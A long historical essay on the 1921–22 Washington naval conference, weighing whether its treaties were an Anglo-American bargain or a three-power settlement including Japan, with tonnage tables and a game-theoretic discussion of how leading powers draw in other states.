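# Two-power cores in multilateral arms control, from the Washington treaties of 1922 to US–China talks on AI

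## The Washington treaties of 1922 and the idea of a two-power core

In some arms control agreements with many signatories, two leading states first settle the main terms between themselves, and other states then join. Such a pair is a *two-power core*. The naval settlement of 1922, reached at a conference in Washington, may be an example. It held the battle fleets of five states to fixed sizes until the end of 1936. The United States and Britain could have equal fleets, Japan a fleet three fifths as large, and France and Italy fleets a third as large each. It is disputed whether the settlement was essentially an Anglo-American bargain or one among three powers.

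### Why the conference met

The First World War took Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia out of the naval race. Germany and Austria-Hungary had lost, Russia was in civil war, and by the U.S. Naval Institute's count only five great powers remained in 1921. But the building continued. The United States was still completing its 1916 programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers (ships with a battleship's guns but more speed and usually less armour). Japan's parliament, the Diet, had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain had to try to match both countries, and Tadashi Nakatani, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, judges that the Royal Navy could have finished no better than third.

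The expense was very large for countries just out of a war. According to the Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921), the Diet passed a budget in March 1921 that put half the national revenue into armaments, and it warned that public discipline was slipping as people found it harder to make a living. By November the United States had spent over $330 million on fifteen unfinished ships, according to the opening-day speeches of President Warren Harding and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, which the Senate printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). American public opinion favoured disarmament, and Senator William Borah of Idaho led a campaign in Congress for talks with Britain and Japan.

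Conflict in the Pacific was also a real possibility. The American and Japanese navies each regarded the other as the most likely enemy. Britain had been Japan's ally since 1902, and the United States wanted the alliance to end. In China, the European powers and Japan had competed for decades over territory, railways and trading privileges, and Japanese troops had taken Germany's leased territory on the Shantung peninsula in 1914.

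### Who came and what they signed

Harding invited Britain, France, Italy and Japan to discuss armaments. Hughes told the delegates that the president would have liked to invite every power, but that these states and the United States "control in the main the armament of the world." Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal came only to discuss Pacific and Far Eastern questions. Harding did not invite Germany or Soviet Russia. The conference ran from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922 and produced three main treaties.

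| Treaty | Signed | Signatories | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Power | 13 December 1921 | United States, British Empire, France, Japan | Respect for one another's Pacific islands; a joint conference if a dispute arose |
| Five-Power | 6 February 1922 | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Limits on capital ships and aircraft carriers |
| Nine-Power | 6 February 1922 | The same five, with Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal | Respect for China's sovereignty and territory; equal commercial opportunity there |

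The Four-Power Treaty replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, explained in a speech excerpted in the *Directory and Chronicle* (1927) that the treaty would run for ten years and that the Anglo-Japanese agreement would lapse once the four powers had ratified it. Italy did not sign because it had no islands in the Pacific. The Netherlands and Portugal were not parties either, although they had possessions in the region. The official British record, UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Japan, and the United States* (1921), lists an identical communication to those two governments about the treaty.

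The agreements differed in how open they were to new members. The Nine-Power Treaty (*Treaty between the United States of America, Belgium, the British Empire, China...*, 1922) required its signatories to invite other states with treaty relations with China to adhere. The Five-Power Treaty, as reproduced in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922), has no such clause, but it barred signatories from building warships above its size limits for outside states and from selling or giving their own warships to a foreign navy. The U.S. State Department's index of the conference papers also lists a separate treaty on submarines and poison gas.

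### Capital ships, standard tons and the ratio

The Five-Power Treaty mainly limited *capital ships*, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. For new construction, the signatories defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches.

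They also needed a common way of weighing a ship. *Standard displacement* was the weight of the completed ship, ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. A ton was 2,240 pounds. Because fuel did not count, a navy that had to cross oceans could carry more of it without using up its tonnage allowance.

| Power | Capital ship limit (tons) | Ratio | Capital ships kept at the start | Aircraft carrier limit (tons) |
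|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 18 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 22 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 10 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 | 60,000 |

The ratio comes from dividing each capital ship limit by 105,000, which gives 5 for both the United States and Britain. The limits applied to replacement tonnage, so the five navies would reach them as old ships wore out. At the start Britain kept 580,450 tons, well over its eventual limit, and the United States kept 500,650. With some exceptions, nobody could begin a new capital ship for ten years. The United States could finish two already under construction, Britain could build two, and France and Italy could lay down new tonnage in 1927 and 1929.

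These terms developed from a plan that Hughes read to the conference on its first day. The United States would scrap all fifteen of its unfinished capital ships. Britain would stop work on four new battlecruisers, and Japan would give up seven ships that it had launched, was building or had gathered material for, along with eight more that were only planned. All three would scrap older vessels as well. Hughes proposed a ratio of 10:10:6, or 5:5:3, for the three navies. He left France and Italy for "later consideration" because, he said, the war had affected their fleets in unusual ways. France accepted its figure only after Hughes appealed in writing to its prime minister, Aristide Briand.

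The final treaty left out a large part of the plan. Hughes had also wanted to limit the total tonnage of *auxiliary ships*, the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that make up the rest of a fleet. His limits for auxiliary surface vessels were 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. The treaty capped the size and guns of an individual cruiser but let each navy build as many as it liked.

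### Three tests for a two-power core

Three tests distinguish whether two states dominate an agreement, whether they created it, and whether they can hold it together. Two states can dominate an agreement without having created it, and creating one does not ensure that they can hold it together.

The *timing* test is whether the two powers settled the main terms before the others took part. The main terms are the ones the agreement exists to fix, which at Washington means above all the ratio. Two powers that agree in advance on their own equality but leave everyone else's share open pass only in part. Hughes's opening plan fits the idea of a two-power core poorly in Japan's case, because it gave Japan's figures in the same document as those for Britain and the United States. It fits much better in the case of France and Italy. Private dealings before the conference could still change this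 assessment.

*Authorship* concerns whether the others joined terms they had not written. Small amendments do not count for much, but a new article that alters the strategic effect of the whole treaty does. Japan obtained such an article when Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led its delegation, secured Article XIX, which barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or fortifications on specified islands in the Pacific.

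The last test, *dependence*, is whether the agreement would fail if either of the two core powers left but could survive the departure of any other signatory. If a third state's departure would also end the agreement, the core has three members. Under the terms of the Five-Power Treaty, notice of termination from any one signatory would end it for all five, so Italy had the same legal power to end it as the United States. But the remaining four could always have signed a new treaty among themselves, and whether they would have wanted to depended on who had left. The better evidence is therefore what governments did when one of them refused to go on.

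### How a pair brings other states in

A third state needs a reason to sign. The simplest is a *shared benefit*, meaning that the state expects to be better off under the agreement than before. The political scientist Robert Keohane built an influential account of international institutions on this idea. In Terry Moe's summary in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), Keohane accepts that powerful states create institutions for their own purposes, but holds that others join only because they gain too. Kato's reasoning in 1921 was somewhat similar. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says he saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as the Japanese one, making the American fleet less of a threat.

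If the benefit is too small, the pair can add a *side payment*, meaning money or something else given to a state in return for accepting terms it dislikes. Nakatani treats Article XIX as compensation for Japan's lower ratio, because an American fleet would find it harder to fight in the western Pacific without strong bases there.

The pair can also change the *outside option*, meaning what a state can expect if it refuses. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber gave the best-known account of this mechanism in *Ruling the World* (2000), where he called it "go-it-alone power". In his argument, two or more important states set up an agreement that nobody is forced to join. They do so because they gain from it, and they would still gain if the rest stayed away. Once the agreement exists, no state can go back to the way things were, so a state that preferred the earlier situation must choose between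 joining and being left out. It may rationally join and still be worse off than if the agreement had never existed.

Suppose that states A, B and C each get 10 from the present situation, on some scale of how well they do.

| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agreement | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B agree, C stays out | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| All three agree | 15 | 15 | 6 |

C would prefer no agreement, which is worth 10 to it. But A and B do better by going ahead, with or without C, so C can only choose between staying out, worth 4, and signing, worth 6. It signs, and although an observer at the ceremony would think all three parties were willing, C ends up 4 points below where it began. If C could have kept its original 10 by refusing, A and B would have needed a side payment of at least 4 to bring it in. They avoid that payment because they can go ahead without C.

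The result depends on the middle row. A and B have go-it-alone power only because 13 is more than 10, and C gives way only because 4 is less than 6. Gruber's later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2009), makes the same point in terms of a capacity, which most states lack, to remove the status quo from the feasible alternatives.

Gruber's main cases are economic ones, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and European monetary union. In trade, exclusion hurts because an outsider's exporters lose ground to competitors inside. With arms limits, C may gain from being outside if it can build freely while A and B cap their forces. If the middle row were 8, 8 and 12, A and B would no longer go ahead alone, since each would drop from 10 to 8. C could then hold out for terms worth at least 10 to it. Britain had a similar worry in 1921. Nakatani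 writes that France and Italy had to take part to relieve British fears of being the only European country under a naval treaty, and this gave the two countries some leverage.

A pair that wants to use go-it-alone power in arms control therefore needs a way to leave states worse off if they refuse. It might threaten to outbuild the state that refuses, or withhold trade, loans or technology. The Five-Power Treaty's ban on selling warships had a mild effect of this kind on small states that bought their ships abroad, but little effect on France and Italy, which had their own shipyards.

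The theory is also hard to apply to particular cases because it depends on what a government would have preferred in circumstances that never occurred. Moe finds Gruber's idea correct in principle but notes that each country's expected benefits under the alternatives are difficult to work out. Even the roles in NAFTA are unclear. Moe's summary describes the United States and Canada as the prime movers and Mexico as the reluctant joiner, whereas Gruber's own *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999) places Canada with Mexico among the governments that intensely disliked the arrangement. Richard Rosecrance, reviewing the book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, welcomed its insight into why states join institutions when the balance of power suggests they should not, but was less persuaded by its explanation of why weaker states now combine against stronger ones less often.

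The difficulty with the Washington treaties lies in the top row of the table, "No agreement". In 1921 that meant continuing a building race that was already under way, against an American economy that could outlast the others. A Japanese government might count even a ratio of three to five as a gain compared with that race, but the ratio was a loss compared with a Pacific in which nobody was racing. American shipbuilding had done much to impose that loss before any pair had agreed on anything. So we cannot tell from a signature on unequal terms alone which of the three mechanisms produced it.

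The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* looked to the conference for lessons as the United States and China faced a possible arms race. The two governments have since discussed AI at their 2026 summits, and other countries may again have to decide whether to accept terms that two powers have agreed on.

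## The case that Washington was an Anglo-American bargain

On one reading of the Washington settlement, everything important in it followed from Britain's decision to accept a United States fleet equal to its own, which was the largest in the world. Limits that left out either country would have been worth little, because Britain had the most ships and the United States had the most money to build them. Once the two were equal and on good terms, Japan, France and Italy had little to bargain with. The final treaty allowed those three countries 665,000 tons of capital ships in total, against 1,050,000 for Britain and the United States together.

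Historians rarely call the Washington settlement an Anglo-American bargain outright. Capistrano (2022), surveying writing on the conference in *Far Eastern questions*, finds that some historians see Britain as part of an Anglo-American combine that imposed a new kind of diplomacy on Japan. One example he cites, a 1989 work by Sakai, treats British and American diplomacy there as essentially aligned. Capistrano himself thinks Britain acted more as a mediator between the United States and Japan.

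Two contributors to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) come close to the Anglo-American reading. B. J. C. McKercher describes British naval policy in the 1920s as a retreat in three steps. Britain gave up the two-power standard (a fleet to match the next two combined) in 1920–21, conceded parity with the United States in capital ships and aircraft carriers at Washington, and extended parity to smaller ships in 1930. But he places the crucial change between 1927 and 1930, after a naval conference had failed over cruisers, so he does not hold that Washington settled the matter. Erik Goldstein finds the conference's significance in Britain's slow drift into the American orbit, which is closer to deference than to a bargain between equals. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the years 1927 to 1936, studied naval competition among the major powers, "especially between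 Britain and the United States". That emphasis fits the Anglo-American reading, but the thesis concerns how the treaties worked later rather than who made them.

### Why Britain accepted an equal fleet

In November 1918 the Royal Navy was nearly as large as all the other remaining major fleets combined. It could not keep that position, because Britain had laid down no capital ships since 1916 while the United States and Japan went on building. By 1920 the Admiralty had concluded in private that the most it could hope for was "a fleet as large as that of any other single power". Britain had therefore accepted the idea of parity before the Washington conference met.

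The main reason was money. In McKercher's account, Britain came out of the war with large debts, weakened trade and fewer overseas investments. Some two million soldiers left the forces within about a year, and the government needed money for the unemployed. In March 1921 the Cabinet reluctantly funded four giant battlecruisers to answer the American programme, but few ministers wanted to go further. Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, warned his colleagues that the Americans had a good chance of becoming the strongest naval power if they put up the money and persevered. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, told the other leaders of the Empire that a race against America would be "the most fateful mistake of all".

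The United States was also Britain's creditor. In September 1921 Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, reminded Churchill that if Britain would not stop building ships and drop its association with Japan, the Americans could always ask it to at least pay the interest on its debt. This is some of the best evidence for the Anglo-American reading, because it shows the foreign secretary treating shipbuilding, the Japanese alliance and the war debt as linked issues in Britain's dealings with Washington.

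Goldstein argues that Britain also had a European motive. British leaders feared that France would dominate the continent, and they wanted American friendship as insurance. On this view, Britain accepted naval parity with the United States to secure that friendship as well as a halt to shipbuilding.

It is less certain that the United States would have won a naval race, or even entered one. In January 1921 the British ambassador, Sir Auckland Geddes, sent home a newspaper article that he suspected reflected Harding's views. It forecast that the American navy would pass the British one within three years and suggested putting off negotiations until then. Sir William Tyrrell of the Foreign Office thought the new ships would exist only on paper unless the American Middle West came to support a big navy, and he expected the new administration to face pressure of its own to cut spending. If he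 was right, Britain conceded equality to a fleet that Congress might never have paid for. But the only way to find out was to keep building, which the Cabinet most wanted to avoid.

### Hughes's plan and Balfour's reply

On 12 November 1921, Hughes offered parity between Britain and the United States on terms that required Britain to give up a real lead. His plan left Britain with 604,450 tons of capital ships at the start, against 500,650 for the United States and 299,700 for Japan. As the navies replaced their old ships, the limits would become 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan.

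Britain's advantage looked larger still if one counted only ships in service. According to Nakatani in 1914-1918-online, the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. In the text of the opening speeches by Harding and Hughes, Hughes also counted the work already done on unfinished ships. The United States had far more of this work to count, since several of its new ships were between 60 and more than 80 per cent complete. Hughes reached equality with Britain by counting these ships as American strength and then offering to scrap them.

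The British accepted within three days. On 13 November the naval advisers to their delegation said they were "fully in accord" with the proposed relative strengths, although they doubted that a ten-year halt in building was feasible. Sir Robert Borden, the Canadian delegate, urged acceptance because the United States had the resources to outstrip the Empire in any competition. On 15 November Arthur Balfour, the former prime minister who led the delegation, told the conference that Britain agreed with the plan "in spirit and principle" and thought the proportions reasonable. Kato spoke next and, in Capistrano's account, was far more muted, accepting the plan in principle but saying that Japan might need modifications. The Spectator (1921) reported that the three powers did not settle on 5:5:3 until 15 December.

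A British Naval Staff paper of 5 October helps explain Balfour's quick answer. The staff had already accepted equality with the United States in the Atlantic, and it recommended that both countries have a 3:2 margin over Japan. Hughes's 5:3 ratio gave them slightly more. The staff disagreed with him chiefly about method, since it wanted to limit the number of ships rather than their tonnage and opposed a building holiday. The two governments had separately reached nearly the same view of the naval order. This supports the Anglo-American reading, although governments can hold the same view without having made a bargain.

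Britain did not give up everything it cared about either. Nakatani points out that the lack of a limit on total cruiser tonnage suited Britain, which needed cruisers more than the other powers did to protect its long sea routes.

### The end of the Japanese alliance

Britain and Japan had renewed their alliance in 1905 and 1911, and it was due to expire in 1921. Hughes let the British know that he viewed renewal "in any form with disquietude" because of how it would affect American opinion of Britain.

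British leaders were divided over renewing the alliance with Japan. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, favoured renewal, and Balfour warned the Imperial Conference that summer against turning a faithful friend into a formidable enemy. The Australian and New Zealand premiers wanted good relations with Japan, while Smuts wanted a settlement with America as the basis of foreign policy. In February the Foreign Office had said it would see no need for the alliance if Britain could count on active American cooperation.

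Balfour tried to satisfy everyone with a three-power agreement, which he drafted before the conference opened. It had three articles:

- The three states would respect one another's territorial rights in the region and consult if another power threatened them.
- If such a threat arose, any two of them could form a purely defensive military alliance, provided they told the third.
- The new agreement would replace earlier treaties on the defence of those rights.

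The first article let the United States take part without promising to fight. The second let Britain and Japan revive their alliance if Russia or Germany became dangerous again, which made ending it easier on Japan. The draft supports an American naval commentary of the time. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), reprinted by Teaching American History, says that Britain had come to Washington hoping to expand the alliance to include the United States.

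The order in which Balfour shared his draft matters for the Anglo-American reading. He gave it to Hughes on the evening of 11 November, the same day he sent it to London and before he had shown it to his Japanese allies. He asked whether Hughes would object to his sharing it with the Japanese delegation. Hughes was uneasy about the word "treaty", because news that he was discussing one with Balfour would cause alarm across much of the United States, so Balfour crossed it out and wrote "arrangement".

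The Four-Power Treaty retained the promises of respect and consultation, added France and contained no military clauses. Japan therefore lost a formal ally and received a promise of talks in exchange. Capistrano attributes the absence of military clauses largely to the American Senate, which had to ratify the treaty. The Foreign Office had warned before the conference that an agreement without such clauses would be "merely a declaration of policy".

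The claim that Britain traded the alliance for naval parity is too simple. Balfour offered Hughes his draft the night before he learned what the naval plan contained, so he could not have been asking for a particular ratio in return. Goldstein comments that Hughes had no reason to give anything away while the British were offering concessions before the conference had begun. Japan was also not simply the victim of a deal between Britain and the United States. Its foreign minister, Uchida, had told the British ambassador that Japan would welcome talks about converting the alliance into a three-power agreement.

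### What Hughes offered France, and what he threatened

France had no say in this. On 5 December the French ambassador, Jules Jusserand, told Hughes that René Viviani, a French delegate, wanted to join the naval conversations. Viviani feared that the others would fix a principle that would count against France when its turn came. Hughes recorded his answer in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921). He said that the ratio among Britain, the United States and Japan had to come first because those three could go on building against each other, whereas the war had left France in a different situation. He assured Jusserand that nothing under discussion harmed French interests.

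Viviani was right to worry. In November the French had publicly claimed naval equality with Japan and then backed away. The Australian and New Zealand Press Association reported that the claim had made an unpleasant impression, and Briand said that capital ships were not France's main interest. But on 16 December, the day after the three powers agreed on their ratio, the French delegates asked to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each. The Spectator was unsure whether they were serious. The ten ships would have totalled 350,000 tons, more than the treaty later allowed Japan.

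Hughes appealed directly to Briand, who was leaving for London. The Morning Oregonian's *Notes by Which Mr. Hughes Brought France Back in Line Are Published* (1921) printed both sides of the exchange. Hughes began by calculating what France would keep under equal treatment, a cut in the same proportion as the American one. France's seven dreadnoughts, modern battleships armed mainly with heavy guns of a single size, would go from about 164,500 tons to 102,000. If France also counted its older battleships, its total would fall from 221,000 tons to 136,000. Both reductions are about 38 per cent.

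He then said he was not asking for this sacrifice. France could keep all its dreadnoughts and go up to 175,000 tons, which was a third of the British or American limit and 73,000 tons more than the proportional cut would have left it.

After the offer came the threat. If there was no agreement, Hughes wrote, Britain and the United States would "very shortly" have navies of over a million tons each. That would be more than six times the French figure, and France could do nothing about it. He claimed that the proposed agreement "really doubles the relative strength of the French navy". The arithmetic supports him:

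| Situation | French capital ships (tons) | Britain or the United States (tons each) | French fleet as a share of either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No agreement, on Hughes's forecast | 164,500 | 1,000,000 | 16% |
| Treaty with a proportional French cut | 102,000 | 525,000 | 19% |
| Treaty with Hughes's offer | 175,000 | 525,000 | 33% |
| Treaty with the French claim of 16 December | 350,000 | 525,000 | 67% |

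If France believed the first row, it had good reason to accept the third. It would scrap no dreadnoughts and save the cost of a race it would lose anyway. It could also build two new battleships within the limit, as the newspaper observed. France could never have obtained the claim in the last row, because Hughes told Briand that the agreement could not go through on that basis.

Hughes also applied gentler pressure. He wrote that Americans were anxious to help France recover economically and would be disappointed to learn that it planned to spend hundreds of millions on battleships, though he did not say that the help depended on France's answer.

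The threat was weak on the British side, because carrying it out would have required Britain to build the fleet that its ministers had spent the year trying not to pay for. Hughes also told Briand that the agreement with Britain and Japan depended on France. He was threatening to let the whole scheme collapse, with great harm to his own side, and to leave France with the blame. The go-it-alone power that Gruber describes is somewhat different, because there the leading states proceed happily without the state that refuses.

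He did not mention that the three larger naval powers might agree to limits without France. France would then have faced two fleets of 525,000 tons each, rather than a million, and could have built as many ships as it could afford. Britain already feared being the only European country under a naval treaty, and on 22 November the Cabinet had called that prospect "a most serious matter". The leverage this gave France may partly explain the extra tonnage in Hughes's offer.

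Briand replied on 18 December that he had instructed his delegates on capital ships "in the sense which you desire", but he refused similar cuts in cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines. The Press Association's *French Demands* speculated that a compromise on these smaller ships might save face for France and let Briand persuade his parliament that he had made the best possible bargain.

Briand's consent was real, but it did not mean that he accepted the reasoning behind the offer. Hughes had based his proposal on existing fleets and dismissed what he called an "academic discussion of national needs". That baseline was bound to favour countries whose shipyards had stayed busy during the war. The French argued from need instead. Briand reminded reporters in London that France had three seas around it and distant colonies with 60 million people, and he complained that others cried "French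 militarism" whenever it mentioned a navy. "We are getting rather tired of this sort of talk," he said. A government could hold that view and still prefer 175,000 tons under a treaty to 164,500 tons in an arms race.

### Timing and authorship

The Anglo-American reading fails the timing test because the two governments had not settled the main terms before Japan, France and Italy took part. The British had tried to. In the summer of 1921 Lloyd George's government pressed for a preliminary conference, and ministers said its main object would be to persuade the United States to give up its plans for a great navy. The American ambassador in London, George Harvey, let them think that his government had agreed, but Hughes had not agreed and refused outright.

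On the eve of the conference, Balfour again asked Hughes what he was going to propose. Hughes smiled and asked him not to press the point. The American plan was in Hughes's safe. Goldstein quotes the diary of Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, who watched the British delegates as Hughes read out the plan the next day. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, "turned the several colors of the rainbow", and one of the admirals went red and then white.

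The British government had not expected much. Sir Eyre Crowe, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had doubted in May that the Americans had "thought out any proposal at all", and Balfour sailed without a negotiating brief. Britain does not seem to have been a secret partner of the United States. The Japanese delegation also heard the figures at the same time as the British.

Capistrano argues that the British had an incentive to let the Americans appear to lead, and he finds British drafting behind several proposals on China that the Americans presented. A defender of the Anglo-American reading might cite this as evidence of hidden British influence. But Capistrano accepts that the naval plan, which contained the ratio, was an American initiative.

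The timing test supports the case better for France and Italy. The upper part of the ratio had been fixed before either country's share came up for decision, and Hughes turned down the French request to join in. But three governments had fixed it, not just Britain and the United States, and Hughes told Jusserand that nothing could be done unless all three agreed.

The United States wrote most of the naval terms. Hughes's original plan would have scrapped about 1.88 million tons of American, British and Japanese capital ships, and the version he described to Briand a month later would have scrapped about 1.86 million. By then the limit for Britain and the United States had risen by 25,000 tons, and Britain had gained its two new battleships. Otherwise the British gladly accepted the American terms, which suited them. The British have a better claim to authorship of the Four-Power Treaty, which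 grew out of Balfour's draft.

France's experience comes closest to what the idea of a two-power core predicts. France asked to take part, had to wait, and then accepted a number that Hughes had chosen. Japan fits the idea less well, because it agreed to the ratio only after winning concessions on the battleship *Mutsu* and the fortification of Pacific bases.

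## The case that Japan was a full party to the settlement

On the rival reading, Japan was a third member of the core. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were the powers able to keep building capital ships against one another, so an agreement that stopped the race needed all three. Japan also kept a battleship that Hughes had planned to scrap and secured a ban on new American bases in the western Pacific.

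The wording of the Five-Power Treaty supports this reading. In the text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, Article II required only the United States, the British Empire and Japan to dispose of all their surplus capital ships, "built or building", once the treaty came into force. Article XIX, on Pacific bases, bound the same three powers. France and Italy signed but took on neither duty, so part of the treaty was an agreement among three powers.

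Historians of Japan have long described the settlement in similar terms. Capistrano traces the idea of a "Washington system" to a 1965 book by Akira Iriye, who saw it as an American initiative. Chihiro Hosoya later called it an "Anglo-American-Japanese cooperative system". Capistrano writes of an equilibrium among the three powers and argues that none of the Washington treaties could have emerged without the others. He uses British archives to answer Ian Nish's objection that British diplomats never saw the treaties as a system. But because the pandemic kept him from visiting the American and Japanese archives, his thesis is better evidence of Balfour's aims than of how the Japanese government made its decisions.

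### Why Japan wanted 70 per cent and took 60

According to Sadao Asada's essay in Goldstein and Maurer, which draws on Japanese naval records, the Japanese navy had believed since 1907 that it needed 70 per cent of American strength. It assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. Seven Japanese ships to ten American ones would give the Americans a margin of 43 per cent, which was too small, but six to ten would give them 67 per cent, which was more than enough. Japanese intelligence reports suggested that American planners also wanted at least three ships to Japan's two. In July 1921 a special navy committee told Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 per cent.

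Kato ignored the committee. He had drawn up the plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers himself, but by February 1919 he was telling members of the Diet that Japan could not keep up in a race with the United States. He thought a country's strength rested on its industry and trade, and that defending Japan mainly meant avoiding war with America through diplomacy. Prime Minister Hara Kei chose him to lead the delegation because he believed no civilian could restrain the navy. According to Asada, Kato was "dumbfounded" by Hughes's opening speech but decided at once that Japan had to accept the plan. He cared more about American bases in the Philippines and Guam than about a few points on the ratio.

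The minister's chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, disagreed. He argued that the United States could turn its industry to building warships once a war had started, so Japan needed a large fleet beforehand. He also held that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, and that 70 per cent was already a concession. He complained of "Anglo-American oppression" and had a dissenting telegram sent to the Naval General Staff without the minister's knowledge. The telegram had no effect, because the minister had already secured the approval of the government and of Admiral Togo, the navy's most revered figure. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, a witness saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that war with America had begun.

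Kato Tomosaburo told Tokyo that Anglo-American coercion was "a fantasy which has never even occurred to us delegates". His statement is evidence against the view that Britain and the United States imposed terms on Japan, although he was also defending a decision that much of his navy would blame him for.

### The private meetings

In late November Hughes and the Japanese were still arguing about Japan's existing naval strength. In the telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes asked Charles Warren, his ambassador in Tokyo, to press for 10:6. Hughes wrote that the true ratio was nearer 10:5, counting work already done on unfinished ships, and that he had suggested 10:6 "to be very liberal". The Japanese count of 100:70.5 left those ships out. Naval officers from the three countries met to review the calculations. Hughes told Jusserand, according to the U.S.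 State Department memorandum, that they hardly differed over the figures, only over whether unfinished ships should count. That was a political question, and it went back to Hughes, Balfour and Kato.

*Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle 1985) uses American records and deciphered Japanese telegrams to reconstruct the talks that followed. According to this account, Kato and Balfour met alone on 1 December. Kato said that reports of American spending in Guam and the Philippines alarmed the Japanese public. Balfour asked whether an understanding about Pacific defences would help him explain a 10:6 ratio at home. Kato said it would, and agreed that Balfour could tell Hughes. Capistrano emphasises this mediation.

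Hughes at first doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own islands, and he suggested a looser arrangement. If either the United States or Japan wanted to build fortifications in the Pacific, it would notify the other, which could then end the whole naval agreement.

All three men met on 2 December. In 1936, when Britain wanted to renew Article XIX, a State Department official read parts of the minutes aloud to colleagues, and one of them, Robert Pell, included them in his *Memorandum of Conversation*. According to Pell's record, Kato said he still believed that Japan was entitled to 70 per cent but did not want to argue about technicalities. His difficulty was justifying 60 per cent to his own people. The battleship *Mutsu* had steamed 500 miles under her own power and gone into commission two days earlier, and he could hardly defend scrapping her. It would help him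 if the United States agreed not to add to its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would do the same in Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and Oshima.

Hughes replied that he could consider a freeze on fortifications only as part of a package in which Japan also accepted the naval plan and the Four-Power Treaty. By 12 December they had outlined a deal in which Japan would accept the 10:6 ratio and the freeze would cover the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but not Hawaii, Australia or New Zealand. They still had to decide what to do about *Mutsu*.

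### What the *Mutsu* cost

Hughes had planned to leave each navy one very modern capital ship: *Maryland* for the United States, *Hood* for Britain and *Nagato* for Japan. *Mutsu* was *Nagato*'s sister ship, so keeping her would give Japan two. On 12 December Hughes said that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would "have to build", according to the naval history site Navy General Board, which draws on the notes of Maurice Hankey, a British official who sat in on the bargaining.

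The next day he proposed to finish two American battleships. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing to match them. Even *Hood*, he said, was designed before the Battle of Jutland in 1916, which had taught navies a good deal about how big ships sank. He wanted to build two of Britain's four planned giant battlecruisers and offered to scrap more old ships in return. Britain had formally ordered the four a few weeks before the conference as bargaining counters, and the Treasury did not intend to pay for them. Kato had no instructions on this but said he would risk agreeing. Hughes refused, because the ships would upset his calculations of American and British equality, and insisted on a limit of 35,000 tons each.

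They met twice more on 14 December. Balfour offered to scrap four older battleships, and Hughes asked for the battlecruiser *Tiger* as well. Balfour kept *Tiger*, gave up the giant design and accepted two ships of 35,000 tons. The most stubborn argument over *Mutsu* was therefore between Britain and the United States, the supposed partners, and Kato had been willing to side with Balfour.

The treaty recorded these exchanges:

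| Power | Ships added to Hughes's plan | Ships scrapped in exchange | Capital ships afterwards | Tonnage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| United States | *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, both already under construction | *North Dakota*, *Delaware* | 18 | 525,850 |
| British Empire | Two new ships of up to 35,000 tons | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion* | 20 | 558,950 |
| Japan | *Mutsu* | *Settsu* | 10 | 301,320 |

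The long-term limits rose to make room:

| Power | Hughes's limit (tons) | Final limit (tons) | Increase (tons) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 500,000 | 525,000 | 25,000 |
| British Empire | 500,000 | 525,000 | 25,000 |
| Japan | 300,000 | 315,000 | 15,000 |

Each limit rose by 5 per cent, so the ratio stayed at exactly 5:5:3. Japan kept *Mutsu* but gained no ground overall on the other two navies, and it lost some in the newest ships. Hughes's plan would have left each navy with one of these. After the compromise Japan had two, the United States had three and Britain, once it had finished building, also had three. A Japanese admiral who cared only about fighting power might have preferred to scrap *Mutsu*.

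Kato's reasons were political. The New Zealand Herald's *The Naval Ratio* (1921) reported that he had pleaded earnestly for the ship because of the intense feeling about her in Japan. His success shows that Japan could make the others reopen the American plan, revise their own fleets and pay for new construction. But Japan could not change the ratio, the part of the plan Hughes cared about most.

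### The freeze on Pacific bases

On 15 December the three governments announced they would maintain the status quo in their "outlying insular possessions" in the Pacific. The statement exempted Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand and "the islands composing Japan proper", but nobody had defined that last phrase. The Japanese government thought the phrase included the Bonin Islands and Amami-Oshima, which it governed as part of Japan, but Hughes and Balfour disagreed.

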